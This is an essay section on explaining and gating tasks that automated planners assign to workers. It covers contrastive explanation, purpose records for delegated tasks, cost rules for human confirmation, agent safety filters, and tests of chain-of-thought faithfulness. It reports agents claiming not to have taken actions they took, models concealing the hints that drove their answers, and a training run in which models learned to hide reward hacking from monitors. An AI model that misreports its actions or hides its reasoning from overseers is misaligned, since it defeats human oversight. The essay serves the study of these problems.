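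For example, suppose the technician at the chemical plant asks why she should close valve 12 and not valve 11. The goal is to stop the water to pump 3. Closing valve 11 takes two minutes and closing valve 12 takes five. In her picture both would work, so valve 11 is better. The planner's model differs from hers in four ways:

- Valve 11 no longer seals properly.
- The pump's new seal comes from a different supplier.
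- Closing valve 12 also cuts the cooling to a heat exchanger.
- An operator is watching the exchanger's temperature.

The planner searches for the smallest set of these facts that would change her mind. The fault in valve 11 is enough, because it rules out her alternative, and the supplier is irrelevant to the choice of valve. So the planner can give a good contrastive explanation by answering only, "Valve 11 no longer seals properly."

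But it also leaves out the heat exchanger, because the technician didn't know about the exchanger and so had no objection based on it. A method that looks for the smallest correction can therefore tell people least about the dangers they have never heard of. If a colleague later mentions the exchanger, valve 12 will look like a bad choice again until someone tells her about the operator. A planner can instead look for corrections that will still justify its plan whatever other facts from its model the person learns. In this case it would have to mention the operator as well as the faulty valve. The designers would need to add a separate rule to make sure that she hears about the hazard itself.

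Another problem is that model reconciliation treats the planner's model as correct, as Zahedi and colleagues note. If the planner has the wrong valve number and the technician has the right one, the algorithm will treat her belief as the mistake, so she needs a way to correct the planner. The planner also has to estimate what she already believes, which is harder for someone on her first day than for someone whose training is on record. Sometimes it can avoid the problem by choosing the plan she expects, even if that plan is a little less efficient.

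Other methods start from the alternative the person has in mind. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that took road A. To explain why, the system works out what would have happened if the vehicle had taken another route. If the other route would have been slower, the explanation is that the vehicle took road A to save time.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) applies contrastive explanation to programs that choose their actions using explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Its contrastive explanations were significantly shorter than full ones. The paper also discusses an earlier experiment on autonomous vehicles, in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve people's understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations, but did make people significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision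 or near miss. This could be useful in safety-relevant work.

### Turning a score into a sentence

Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, start from a utility function, a formula that scores each option on several factors, multiplies each factor by a weight and adds up the results. Their algorithm breaks the recommended action's score into its factors, sorts them by weight and keeps the largest few. It then turns each factor into a sentence that recommends an action if the factor counts in its favour, or warns about it if the factor counts against it. In their example, a boat is useful for crossing a river because it floats, and a car is not useful because it doesn't.

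They tested the algorithm on chess, using the engine Stockfish, whose utility function has more than 100 factors. To keep the games manageable, they used only endgames, with at most 12 pieces on the board. They also let experts add factors that the engine's function lacked, which in this case were whether a move captures a piece, gives check, or leads to checkmate.

The experiment had 60 participants, none of them experts, who played nine games a day for three days. They received help only in the middle three games each day, so the other six measured how well they played without it. There were four groups:

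- One group got no help.
- One saw the best move highlighted.
- One saw the best move and a sentence based on the engine's own factors.
- One saw the best move and sentences that could also use the three added factors.

The groups did not differ significantly on the first day. Over the whole experiment, the group whose sentences could use the added factors won significantly more often than the group with no help and the group that saw only highlighted moves. It also made better moves than the group with no help, but not significantly better moves than the group that saw only highlighted moves. The group whose sentences used only the engine's factors did not do significantly better than either of those two groups.

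Good reasons can apparently teach people something they can use later without help. A technician, for example, might learn enough from explained tasks to notice when an instruction is wrong. However, each group had only about 15 people, and the difference between the two groups that got sentences was not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that the added factors made the difference.

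On the first two days, participants who got sentences based only on the engine's factors were significantly more likely than those with no help to think they had improved, although their play was not significantly better. An explanation can make people feel they understand a task before they get better at it.

Das and Chernova added checkmate, the aim of the game, because the engine's utility function had no factor for it. The function measured things like how freely the pieces could move and how safe the king was. These are useful signs that a player is doing well, but they don't tell a beginner what the player is trying to achieve, so someone who knew the aim had to add it. The sentences about checkmate are justifications rather than traces, because they give a good reason for a move without using a factor from the engine's score.

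### Where these answers stop

If the planning software at the chemical plant used all of these methods, the technician could learn that she got the job because her colleague would refuse it, that valve 11 is faulty, and that the chosen plan scored well because it wastes little water. She might still not know the reason for shutting off the water.

She can't learn this from the negotiation tree, because nothing in it depends on what the tasks are. In the five-task example, task 4 could be filing a report or silencing an alarm that should stay on, and the tree would be the same if the costs were the same. The couriers in Ballymena were asking about assignment, so they would find this kind of answer useful if the platform were willing to reveal its figures.

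A utility function has a similar limit. It can show that an option scored well, but not why its factors and weights were chosen.

Model reconciliation comes closer. The goal is part of the planner's model, so if the technician doesn't know the goal, the planner can include it in the correction. This works when one program plans the whole repair. But suppose a planning agent has split the repair into nine tasks and passed one of them to a scheduling agent. The scheduling agent's goal may be only that someone closes valve 12 by three o'clock. It can explain why the technician should take the stairs to the valve rather than the lift, but it can't explain why the valve needs to be closed, because its model doesn't include the pump.

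A language model could write an answer that mentions one anyway, but it would be a guess.

### A record that travels with the task

To answer a purpose question, the app needs information from whoever set the goal. The most direct way to provide it is to attach a short record to the task and keep it attached as the task passes from one agent to the next. For the valve, an invented record might look like this:

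| Field | Entry | What the worker can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Close valve 12 and silence its alarm for 40 minutes | What should I do? |
| Parent goal | Isolate pump 3 so that a crew can replace its seal | What is this for? |
| Requester | Dana Ruiz, maintenance | Who wants it? |
| Authorisation | Permit 118, covering valve 12 and its alarm until 16:00 | Who allowed it, and does that cover everything? |
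| Route | Planning agent, scheduling agent, work app | Where could the instruction have changed? |
| Status | Active | Does anyone still need it? |

If the technician asks what the task is for, the app gives the parent goal. If she asks why anyone wants that, the app moves up another level, as MYCIN did. A person who can answer for the goal should be at the top of the chain.

Each agent should add to the record without rewriting what is already there. Otherwise "replace the seal on pump 3" could become "isolate pump 3" and then "close valve 12". Each version would accurately describe the next agent's job, but the last would no longer include the purpose.

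The goal and the authorisation need separate fields because a task can serve a legitimate goal without anyone having approved it. For example, a permit might cover the valve but not its alarm.

The status field matters because plans change. Tomašev and colleagues, whose delegation framework appeared in the first section, list events that should make a delegator revise its plan, including a changed task specification, a cancellation and a security alert. They want the response to reach the whole chain of delegation. If maintenance cancels the pump repair, the valve task should disappear from the technician's phone. A message containing only the instruction would give her no way to find out that the repair had been cancelled.

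Even a complete record can be wrong, because it shows only that the planning agent connected valve 12 with the pump repair. The technician or a reviewer would still have to check it against the permit or a drawing of the pipes. Model reconciliation becomes more useful now that the app has the real goal and can explain how closing the valve serves it.

### What exists and what is only a proposal

Keeping this kind of record inside a single program is an old technique, used in MYCIN and XPLAIN. Some modern goal-based agents also store their goals and actions in a tree. The allocator and the sentence generator are working research programs, but their human tests involved students imagining shared jobs and people playing chess endgames. The tests did not measure whether workers who received real tasks could spot a bad one.

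Passing the reason along a chain of separate agents is harder. Agents can already exchange messages through shared protocols such as Google's A2A, which can carry a task's purpose but don't require anyone to supply it. Tomašev and colleagues propose a much fuller system, in which delegation transfers authority and responsibility along with the task. They also want strict auditability, so that people can trace who was responsible for a success or a failure. They argue that delegation between AI agents is currently so opaque that it is hard to tell incompetence from malice. The technician has the same problem when she can't tell whether she is looking at a wrong valve number or an intruder's message. An audit after an accident would come too late for her, so she needs to see the relevant part of the record before she turns the handle.

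The proposal also includes contracts that protect both sides. A worker could receive compensation if the delegator cancels a task, and could renegotiate if circumstances changed. Before awarding a task, the delegator would check digital certificates showing that the worker has the right skills. The technician would benefit from a similar certificate showing that the requester has the authority to order the task.

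Confidentiality need not prevent this. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that when a task involves sensitive data, a trusted service could confirm its progress without revealing the raw activity logs. Such a service could perhaps also vouch for a task's secret purpose, as a site safety officer might.

Keeping a full record of every task could take more effort than some tasks are worth, so the framework allows tasks that are short, predictable and of little consequence to skip most of the process. That seems sensible for a takeaway delivery, but closing a valve also takes only a few minutes, and an agent that has received only that instruction may not recognize that it is dangerous. The information that reveals the danger may be further up the chain, so the agent that has the information about the heat exchanger should decide whether the task can skip the record.

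## Rules for deciding when a task needs human confirmation

A supervisor who had to approve 30 orders a day for each of 50 couriers would get 1,500 requests a day and soon stop reading them. A system that assigns work therefore needs a rule for choosing which tasks to hold for human confirmation. A sensible rule depends on how much time a check takes and how much harm it is likely to prevent.

### What a check is worth

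The rule below is an invented illustration, not a published standard, and its numbers are invented too.

Suppose a task has a chance p of being harmful, and a harmful task that goes ahead causes a loss L. With no check, the expected loss is p × L. If a reviewer catches a share d of the harmful tasks she sees, a check reduces the expected loss by p × d × L.

The check also has costs. It takes c worth of the reviewer's time. She will wrongly stop a share f of the good tasks, and each of these mistakes costs G. Since a task has a chance 1 − p of being good, confirmation pays when

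p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·G

For the message about valve 12, suppose a ruined heat exchanger and lost production would cost $500,000. Suppose also that a check takes $20 of a supervisor's time, that she wrongly stops 5% of good tasks, and that each of those delays costs $200. The right-hand side is then about $30.

| Situation | p | d | Saved by the check | Cost of the check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
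| No reason given | 0.002 | 0.5 | $500 | $30 | Hold the task |
| Reason given and checked | 0.0001 | 0.5 | $25 | $30 | Let it proceed |
| No reason given, and the reviewer has little to check | 0.002 | 0.1 | $100 | $30 | Hold the task |

The last row shows a weakness of human confirmation. The check still pays for itself, but the expected loss was $1,000 and $900 of it remains. In fact, the check would be worth its cost if the reviewer caught only one harmful task in 30. A manager could truthfully report that the confirmation step is cost-effective while it stops almost nothing. (A later section covers how often reviewers really catch dangerous requests.)

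The rule also sends fewer tasks to poor reviewers, because their checks save less. A check on the valve task pays if the chance of harm is above about 1 in 8,300 when d is 0.5, but the chance has to be above about 1 in 1,700 when d is 0.1. A plant that applied the rule mechanically might therefore respond to bad reviewing by reviewing less. It would do better to give the reviewer more information, since raising d from 0.1 to 0.5 is worth $400 on this one task, far more than a phone call costs.

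### What triggers a flag now

Nobody can measure p for a single task, so designers use *triggers*, which are observable conditions that stop an action and send it to a person.

In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) have an agent consult a set of written rules before every consequential action, then proceed, change its plan or escalate. It escalates if a rule flatly prohibits the action, the action is irreversible, or it can't tell whether the rules permit the action. They demonstrate this on software that orders stock for supermarkets. Any order above $10,000 needs a human's approval, so a $45,000 purchase order went to a manager.

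*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) sends a plan to a human if its risk exceeds a threshold set for the person who started the job. Irreversible actions, such as sending an email, need explicit authorisation. Permissions can shrink but never grow as one agent delegates to the next, so if Dana Ruiz in maintenance has no authority to silence alarms, no agent acting for her can acquire it. Tallam has built and measured the core of the system but has not yet tested all of it on live agents.

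Singapore's model framework for AI agents similarly recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond limits the user has set.

The main triggers would deal with the valve message as follows:

| Trigger | Example | Would it stop the valve message? |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | A robot can't tell which of two bowls to pick up | No, if the planning agent is sure of its instruction |
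| Irreversibility | An email (Tallam) | Perhaps not, since a valve can reopen and an alarm can come back on |
| Cost | An order above $10,000 (Bandara and colleagues) | Only if somebody has estimated the cost of closing the wrong valve |
| Breach of a rule | Contact with a supplier who is not on the approved list (Bandara and colleagues) | Only if the plant has a rule about silencing alarms |
| Uncertain permission | An agent with more authority than the person it acts for (Tallam) | Yes, if the system checks whether the permit covers the alarm |

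The irreversibility trigger is easy to misapply because a reversible action, such as turning a valve, can cause irreversible damage, such as to an overheated exchanger. The system therefore has to classify an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

### Asking for help at a set error rate

A low-confidence trigger needs a cut-off, but language models' confidence scores are unreliable. Answers that a model scores at 90% may be wrong much more than 10% of the time. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system that sets the cut-off using *conformal prediction*. Even when the scores are poor, this statistical method produces a set of options with a guaranteed chance of including the right one.

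In one of their examples, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model proposes four possible next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model scores all five. KnowNo sets its cut-off like this:

1. Collect N past scenarios in which people have identified the right option. Ren and colleagues used 400.
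2. For each scenario, subtract the model's score for the right option from 1. A large result means the model was far off.
3. Sort the results from smallest to largest. For an allowed error rate ε, take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and call it q. With 400 scenarios and an error rate of 15%, this is the 341st.
4. In a new scenario, keep every option that scores at least 1 − q.
5. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

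If q is 0.7, the cut-off is 0.3. When the plastic bowl scores 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.4, both stay in the set, so the robot asks a human. When the plastic bowl scores 0.9, the robot goes ahead without asking.

The right option will be in the set at least 85% of the time, as long as new scenarios come from the same mix as the old ones. The researchers tighten ε slightly so that the guarantee holds with 99% probability for the scenarios they collected. The guarantee still holds with a worse model, but the system asks more questions. In a kitchen task, the system needed help 67% of the time with its usual model and 86% with GPT-3.5.

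The researchers also had a real robot arm sort toy food by a simulated person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. It completed 74% of the tasks and asked for help at 58% of the steps. A simpler method, tuned to plan equally well, asked for help at 72% of the steps. Without help, the robot completed 38% of the tasks.

The guarantee assumes that the person chooses correctly whenever the right option is in the set, which means that d is 1 in the cost rule. Later work kept this assumption. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the method to teams of robots and also requires users to help faithfully. *Introspective Planning* (2024) has the model write an explanation before the system applies conformal prediction. This explanation helps the robot choose among its options rather than telling a worker what a task is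 for.

KnowNo detects ambiguity in instructions, and "close valve 12" is not ambiguous, so KnowNo wouldn't stop the valve message. A plant could try to calibrate a similar system using records of which past tasks turned out to be harmful. But if one task in 500 is harmful, 400 past tasks will contain fewer than one harmful task on average. A message from an intruder also wouldn't come from the same mix as the plant's ordinary tasks, so the guarantee wouldn't cover it.

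### Execute, ask or refuse

Many safety filters for agents classify actions only as safe or unsafe. In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) argue that this groups actions that nobody should take with actions that may be fine if the user wants them. Their filter, a small language model, reviews each action an agent proposes and decides whether to execute it, ask a person or refuse. It considers the user's request, the agent's earlier steps, the type of software involved and any notes about the user's preferences.

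The researchers trained and tested it on 9,203 labelled steps. About half came from agents working in real office software that the researchers ran themselves, including a code host, a password manager and a medical records system. The rest came from five public benchmarks. Two language models labelled each step independently using a list of 14 triggers. The researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. Four of the triggers lead to execution and five to refusal, such as stealing passwords or destroying audit records. The other five mean that the filter should ask:

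- A safety-critical detail is missing, such as the amount of a payment.
- It is unclear whether the requester has the authority.
- The action is irreversible and has a large effect.
- The target is ambiguous, as when two files have the same name.
- The action depends on something nobody has checked, such as whether a problem is really solved.

For each step, the filter gives probabilities for execute, ask and refuse, written p_E, p_A and p_R. If p_R is at least as high as both of the others, it refuses. Otherwise it calculates

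q_E = p_E / (p_E + p_A)

and executes the action if q_E is at least τ, a threshold that the operator sets. If q_E is lower than τ, it asks. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for execute, 0.3 for ask and 0.1 for refuse. Then q_E is about 0.67, so the filter would ask with τ at 0.68 and execute with τ at 0.5. Changing τ never turns a refusal into anything else.

Chen and colleagues measure two opposite mistakes. The *over-ask rate* is the share of steps that the filter should have executed but asked about. The *under-ask rate* is the share that it should have asked about but executed. With τ at 0.68, the results on 1,436 test steps were:

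| Model | Accuracy | Over-ask rate | Under-ask rate | Share of unacceptable steps refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0% | 8.7% | 29.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 3.7% | 57.8% | 61.0% |

Part of Safety Sentry's lead reflects its familiarity with the researchers' labelling, because it had trained on thousands of examples with the same kind of labels while the other models had only a prompt. On an email service excluded from its training, its lead was much smaller, with 85.4% accuracy against 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, and its over-ask rate rose to 16.5%.

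They chose a threshold of 0.68 because it gave the lowest sum of the two error rates on the test set. When they chose it on separate data instead, they got 0.65 and nearly the same results. The best threshold varied with the software, from 0.38 for a ticketing system to 0.78 for the password manager.

Minimising the sum treats the two mistakes as equally bad, but with the valve figures from the cost rule, failing to check the unexplained task loses $470 on average ($500 minus the $30 cost), while needlessly checking the explained one wastes $5. A plant with these costs would set τ much higher and accept more questions.

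Safety Sentry evaluates an agent's actions in office software, such as sharing a file or closing a ticket. Chen and colleagues did not test it on tasks that software gives to people. The valve message includes a valve number and a duration, and it might come from an account with the right permissions. If Safety Sentry reviewed it, the message could avoid all five ask triggers without giving any reason for the task.

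### A missing reason as a trigger

None of the triggers so far stops a task because its purpose is unknown. Two recent pieces of work come closer.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents abstain from acting when they should. One of its eight scenarios is a high-stakes action without adequate justification. Each test pairs two nearly identical tasks, and an agent passes only if it carries out the one it should and declines or asks about the other. Random guessing can't score above 25%. In the high-stakes scenario, the best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 53% of the pairs. The average was about 36%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 7%. The researchers ran each task only once per model, so small differences between models mean little.

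Even this scenario may be more about permission than purpose. Liu and colleagues compare it to what other researchers call an authority gap, in which nobody has clearly approved the step.

Their results are also a reason not to leave the decision to the agent. Across all eight scenarios, the models completed 81% of the tasks they should have done but declined only 59% of those they should not have done. They declined about as often when a task would change something as when it only asked for a report. In 115 runs, the agent took the action and then claimed it had not. A flag should therefore trigger a mechanism outside the agent that blocks the task.

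*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a mechanism that blocks an agent's next step when a required input is missing, when the agent can't verify something it depends on, or when nobody has approved a high-impact action. The mechanism then asks for the missing item, runs one limited check or hands over to a person. In a test with 144 scenarios and seven families of models, it blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, with usability of 75% to 92% on authorised scenarios.

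One of their examples is a payroll tool that requires an employee's identifier, an amount and a reason for the payment. If a manager types "give Sarah a bonus", the tool can't run, partly because the manager hasn't given a reason. This suggests that a missing reason could easily be made enough on its own to trigger human confirmation. The work app could require a purpose for each task and block any task where that field is blank.

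But a required field only ensures that the agent enters something. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that the usual tests and business metrics reward agents for going ahead, and an agent under that pressure could write "required by the system" and continue. The app would need to require something it can look up, such as a permit number, and then look it up.

*From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers withheld a record that agents needed before acting, and in one condition the requester said that somebody had already checked the record and found it satisfactory. The three agent set-ups went ahead in only 6, 10 and 6 of 43 cases, less often than when the record was missing and the requester said nothing about it. Agents can apparently be suspicious of an unsupported assurance, though some still accepted it.

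A real purpose also makes checking easier. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), an agent had to work out which people in a company's database could be contacted. Given a specified purpose, it produced 108 passages over 30 runs rejecting doubtful records, such as those with a blank consent field. The paper concludes that the agent could have made these judgements all along, but that they decided the outcome only when the purpose was specified. A human reviewer could use a purpose in the same way, by checking a drawing to see whether valve 12 has anything to do with pump 3.

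### Does a missing reason mean danger?

The plant manager who pointed to warehouse pickers could also object that a missing explanation is a poor sign of risk. Most unexplained tasks are harmless, and some well-explained ones are dangerous, like the one with the false story about cleaning. If the system flagged every unexplained task, reviewers would get more requests than they could handle and start approving them unread. Requesters would also learn to avoid the flag by adding a meaningless sentence.

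A good reason, once someone has checked it, is evidence that a task is safe. Without that evidence, the chance of harm stays the same, so a missing reason can matter even when it isn't a sign of danger.

Suppose a plant's software sends out 100,000 tasks, of which 105 are harmful. Half of the tasks come with a reason that someone has checked, and the other half come with none:

| | Tasks | Harmful | Chance of harm |
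|---|---|---|---|
| Checked reason | 50,000 | 5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| No reason | 50,000 | 100 | 1 in 500 |

The manager is right that almost all the unexplained tasks (49,900 of 50,000) are harmless. But an unexplained task is 20 times as likely to be harmful as one with a checked reason. The probability of harm is p in the cost rule, and for the valve this difference is large enough to change the decision.

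A missing reason is a much stronger sign of harm at a plant that routinely supplies reasons. If hardly any tasks come with reasons, an unexplained task is about as likely to be harmful as the average task, roughly 1 in 950. Now suppose 99,000 of the 100,000 tasks have a checked reason and only 10 of those tasks are harmful. The other 95 harmful tasks are among the remaining 1,000, so nearly one unexplained task in ten is harmful.

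Opacity also affects the other terms in the rule. The $500,000 figure depends on somebody knowing about the heat exchanger. A reviewer who has only the message doesn't know what equipment is on the line, so she can't estimate L. She is also less likely to spot a harmful task, which lowers d. If opacity multiplies p by 20 and divides d by 5, as in the valve example, a check still saves four times as much as it would on the explained task, but the reviewer also misses far more harmful tasks.

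The manager is also right that a well-explained task can still be dangerous. For example, a genuine permit to vent toxic gas doesn't make the gas less toxic. So a missing reason shouldn't be the only trigger for human confirmation, and the other triggers should apply even when the reason is good.

### A graded rule

So far the choice has been between letting a task through and asking a reviewer to approve or reject it. A third option is to hold the task until somebody supplies a reason that the reviewer can check. This stops the harmful tasks but delays all the good ones. If each delay costs $200, as before, the average total cost of each option for the valve is:

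| Situation | Let it through | Ask a reviewer | Hold until there is a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason, reviewer catches half | $1,000 | $530 | $200 |
| No reason, reviewer catches a tenth | $1,000 | $930 | $200 |
| Checked reason, reviewer catches half | $50 | $55 | $200 |

For the unexplained valve task, holding is by far the best option. Asking a reviewer for a simple yes or no would be better only if she caught more than 83% of harmful tasks.

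The same arithmetic gives different answers for different losses. With a reviewer who catches half of the harmful tasks, it leads to this graded rule:

| Loss if the task is wrong | No checked reason | Checked reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below $30,000 | Let it through | Let it through |
| $30,000 to $170,000 | Ask a reviewer | Let it through |
| $170,000 to $600,000 | Hold until there is a reason | Let it through |
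| Above $600,000 | Hold until there is a reason | At least ask a reviewer |

The cut-offs come from invented numbers, and each workplace would need its own, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. An unexplained takeaway delivery goes ahead because little is at stake. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly suggests that low-stakes actions that only read information may need no human checkpoint. When the potential loss is largest, a human checks even a well-explained task. Between these extremes, the lack of an explanation matters because it lowers the loss at which a check becomes worthwhile from $600,000 to $30,000.

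If the lack of an explanation cuts the reviewer's catch rate to a tenth, having her give a simple yes or no to an unexplained task is never the cheapest option. Letting the task through is cheapest below about $100,000, and holding it is cheapest above that. On these numbers, a reviewer who receives an unexplained task should spend her time finding the reason for it instead of guessing.

Reversibility matters because it affects the size of the loss. A mistake with valve 12 might cost $10,000 if the alarm is on, because the control room would catch it early, but the loss is $500,000 if the alarm is off. So the app could split the task, letting the technician close the valve straight away but keeping the alarm on until somebody finds the permit. This would use an option that Tallam calls "narrow", which lets an agent continue with fewer permissions.

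When a task goes ahead because someone can undo it, that person has to be told in time to do so. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) sets this condition for software agents, which may act on an unconfirmed assumption if they tell the user while the action can still be undone. In the valve example, the app would notify the control room as the technician closes the valve, rather than waiting for the end-of-shift report.

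The graded rule is also based on the assumption that waiting is cheap. If a pipe has burst and each delay costs $5,000 instead of $200, holding the unexplained task costs about $5,000 on average, letting it through costs $1,000, and asking a reviewer who catches half of the harmful tasks costs about $770. A quick confirmation is then the best choice. The app should determine urgency from a pressure gauge on the pipe, not from the wording of the message.

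## Tests of whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

If a work app blocks every task that has no stated purpose, the easiest way to unblock a task is to have a language model write a purpose for it, and the model will almost always produce something fluent. Researchers have two main tests of whether such text reflects what led to the decision. They can plant a cause and check whether the stated reasons mention it, or they can check whether the stated reasons help anyone predict what the model will do next.

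### Why a fluent reason can be false

MYCIN answered "why?" by looking up the rule it was using, but a language model has no list of rules to look up. It produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, piece by piece, based on the text so far. It has learned from human writing what reasons people give for closing valves, so it can write a typical one whether or not that reason had anything to do with closing valve 12.

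Many models now write out their reasoning, which researchers call a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this reasoning can influence the answer. But the answer can also depend on parts of the prompt that the reasoning doesn't mention.

### Planting a hint

Nobody can observe a model's real reason directly, so researchers add a hint to a question and see whether the answer changes. If it does, they know the hint influenced the answer, and they can check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions it.

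Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this method on 12 models whose weights are public. Here is how one item would work, with an invented question:

1. The researcher asks which change makes vapour bubbles less likely to form in a pump: (A) hotter water, (B) colder water, (C) a longer suction pipe or (D) a higher position for the pump. The model answers B, which is correct.
2. The researcher picks one of the wrong options at random, in this case C. He asks the question again and adds that a Stanford professor of engineering believes the answer is C.
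3. The model now answers C. Its reasoning is that a longer pipe gives the water time to settle, so fewer bubbles form. The answer has moved to the option in the hint, so the item counts as influenced. If the model had stayed with B or switched to D, the researcher would have left the item out.
4. A second language model reads the reasoning and judges whether it openly relies on the hint. It never mentions the professor, so the item counts as unfaithful.

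The faithfulness rate is the share of answers influenced by the hint whose reasoning acknowledges it. Someone who read only the sentence about the water settling might think it was bad engineering, but could not tell that it came from the professor.

A model can also switch to the hinted answer by chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a random guess is unlikely to match the hint, and by keeping only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint.

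### From 2023 to 2026

As Young recounts, Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They biased the prompts for a set of difficult reasoning tasks, for example by attributing an answer to an expert or arranging the sample questions so that the right answers followed a pattern. The biases changed the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention them.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added six types of hint to multiple-choice exam questions and tested two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it. In a further test, models whose training had led them to exploit hints for a higher score mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

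Young's 2026 experiment used the same six types of hint on 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, not counting a hint that only reordered the options. Across those answers, the faithfulness rate was 69.7%, with a range from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more faithful. The type of hint also made a large difference:

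| What the hint states | Faithfulness rate |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The models were most likely to disclose hints that involved breaking rules and least likely to disclose deferring to an expert or to their own earlier answer. This is discouraging for assigned work, where the real reason for a task may well be that another program requested it or the plan already included it.

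The percentages depend heavily on how the reasoning is scored. Young used a second method, which counted reasoning as faithful if it contained certain keywords and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models. For the expert hint, this method gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%. Reasoning that mentions the professor and then argues for C on other grounds would pass a keyword search, but could fail when judged on whether it depended on the hint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the judge was more lenient, and that the model may have changed in between. So figures from different experiments don't show that models have become more honest.

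A worker usually sees only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. In a rougher keyword count, Young found references to the hint in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in the final answer only 28.6% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but a final answer may leave out the hint simply because it is short, and the worker would be uninformed in either case.

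Hint tests also become less useful as models improve, because they work only when the hint changes the model's answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that this is increasingly rare. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no workable tests dedicated to faithful reasoning.

Developers have therefore started to measure *monitorability*, which is roughly how well an observer can detect a particular property of a model's behaviour, such as cheating or, as OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* notes, something harmless like relying on a hint. Newer models are not always easier to monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of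 earlier models. *Monitoring monitorability* lists several reasons to expect monitorability to decline, including training that rewards shorter reasoning, larger models that depend less on written steps, and accidental training pressure on the reasoning itself.

### A training run that put pressure on the reasoning

Google has measured the effects of pressure on a model's reasoning. In *reward hacking*, a model gets a high score through a shortcut that the grader misses. For example, it might write a program that detects the test cases and prints the expected results without solving the problem.

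Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), examined a run where training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who tracked only the wording would have concluded that the model was cheating much less, when it was probably cheating more.

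In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure caused the drop in mentions, although it comes from a small run that was not part of any production model. At the end of the run with pressure, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, had already found that light pressure against bad intentions in the reasoning could improve behaviour, but that heavier pressure taught models to hide those intentions.

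### Rewarding reasons that workers accept

An obvious way for a company to train a model to explain the work it assigns is to reward the model whenever a worker reads the reason and accepts the task. The reward would apply directly to the text, as the pressure did in Google's run, and would favour any reason that workers don't object to.

Suppose a delivery app gives couriers long trips because they rarely refuse them, and the language model that explains the assignments is rewarded when they accept. When the model gives this reason, 60% of couriers accept. When it falsely tells each courier that he is the nearest one, 90% of those who don't check accept, while those who check find out the truth and refuse. If a share v of couriers check, the false reason succeeds with a share 0.9 × (1 − v), so it is rewarded more often than the truth unless over a third of couriers check. These numbers are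 invented, but couriers usually can't see where the other riders are, so in practice v could be close to zero. Training would then make the false reason more common because it worked better, even if nobody at the company intended the deception.

Not every reward on the text has this effect. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* classifies rewards by whether they conflict with the rest of the training. In one of its tests, a model had to keep track of coin flips, and a length penalty that conflicted with this task led it to use abbreviations that no longer clearly showed what it was reasoning about. By the same logic, rewarding acceptance would do little harm when the true reason is one that workers like, such as a short trip for a nearby courier. The conflict arises when the true reason is unwelcome, which is when the worker most needs to hear it.

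It might be better to train models to give explanations that help someone predict their behaviour. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tells the model that a simulator will receive its reasoning and have to predict the model's answer to a slightly different question. A reason that sounds good doesn't help the simulator much if the model doesn't act on it.

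### Predicting what the model will do

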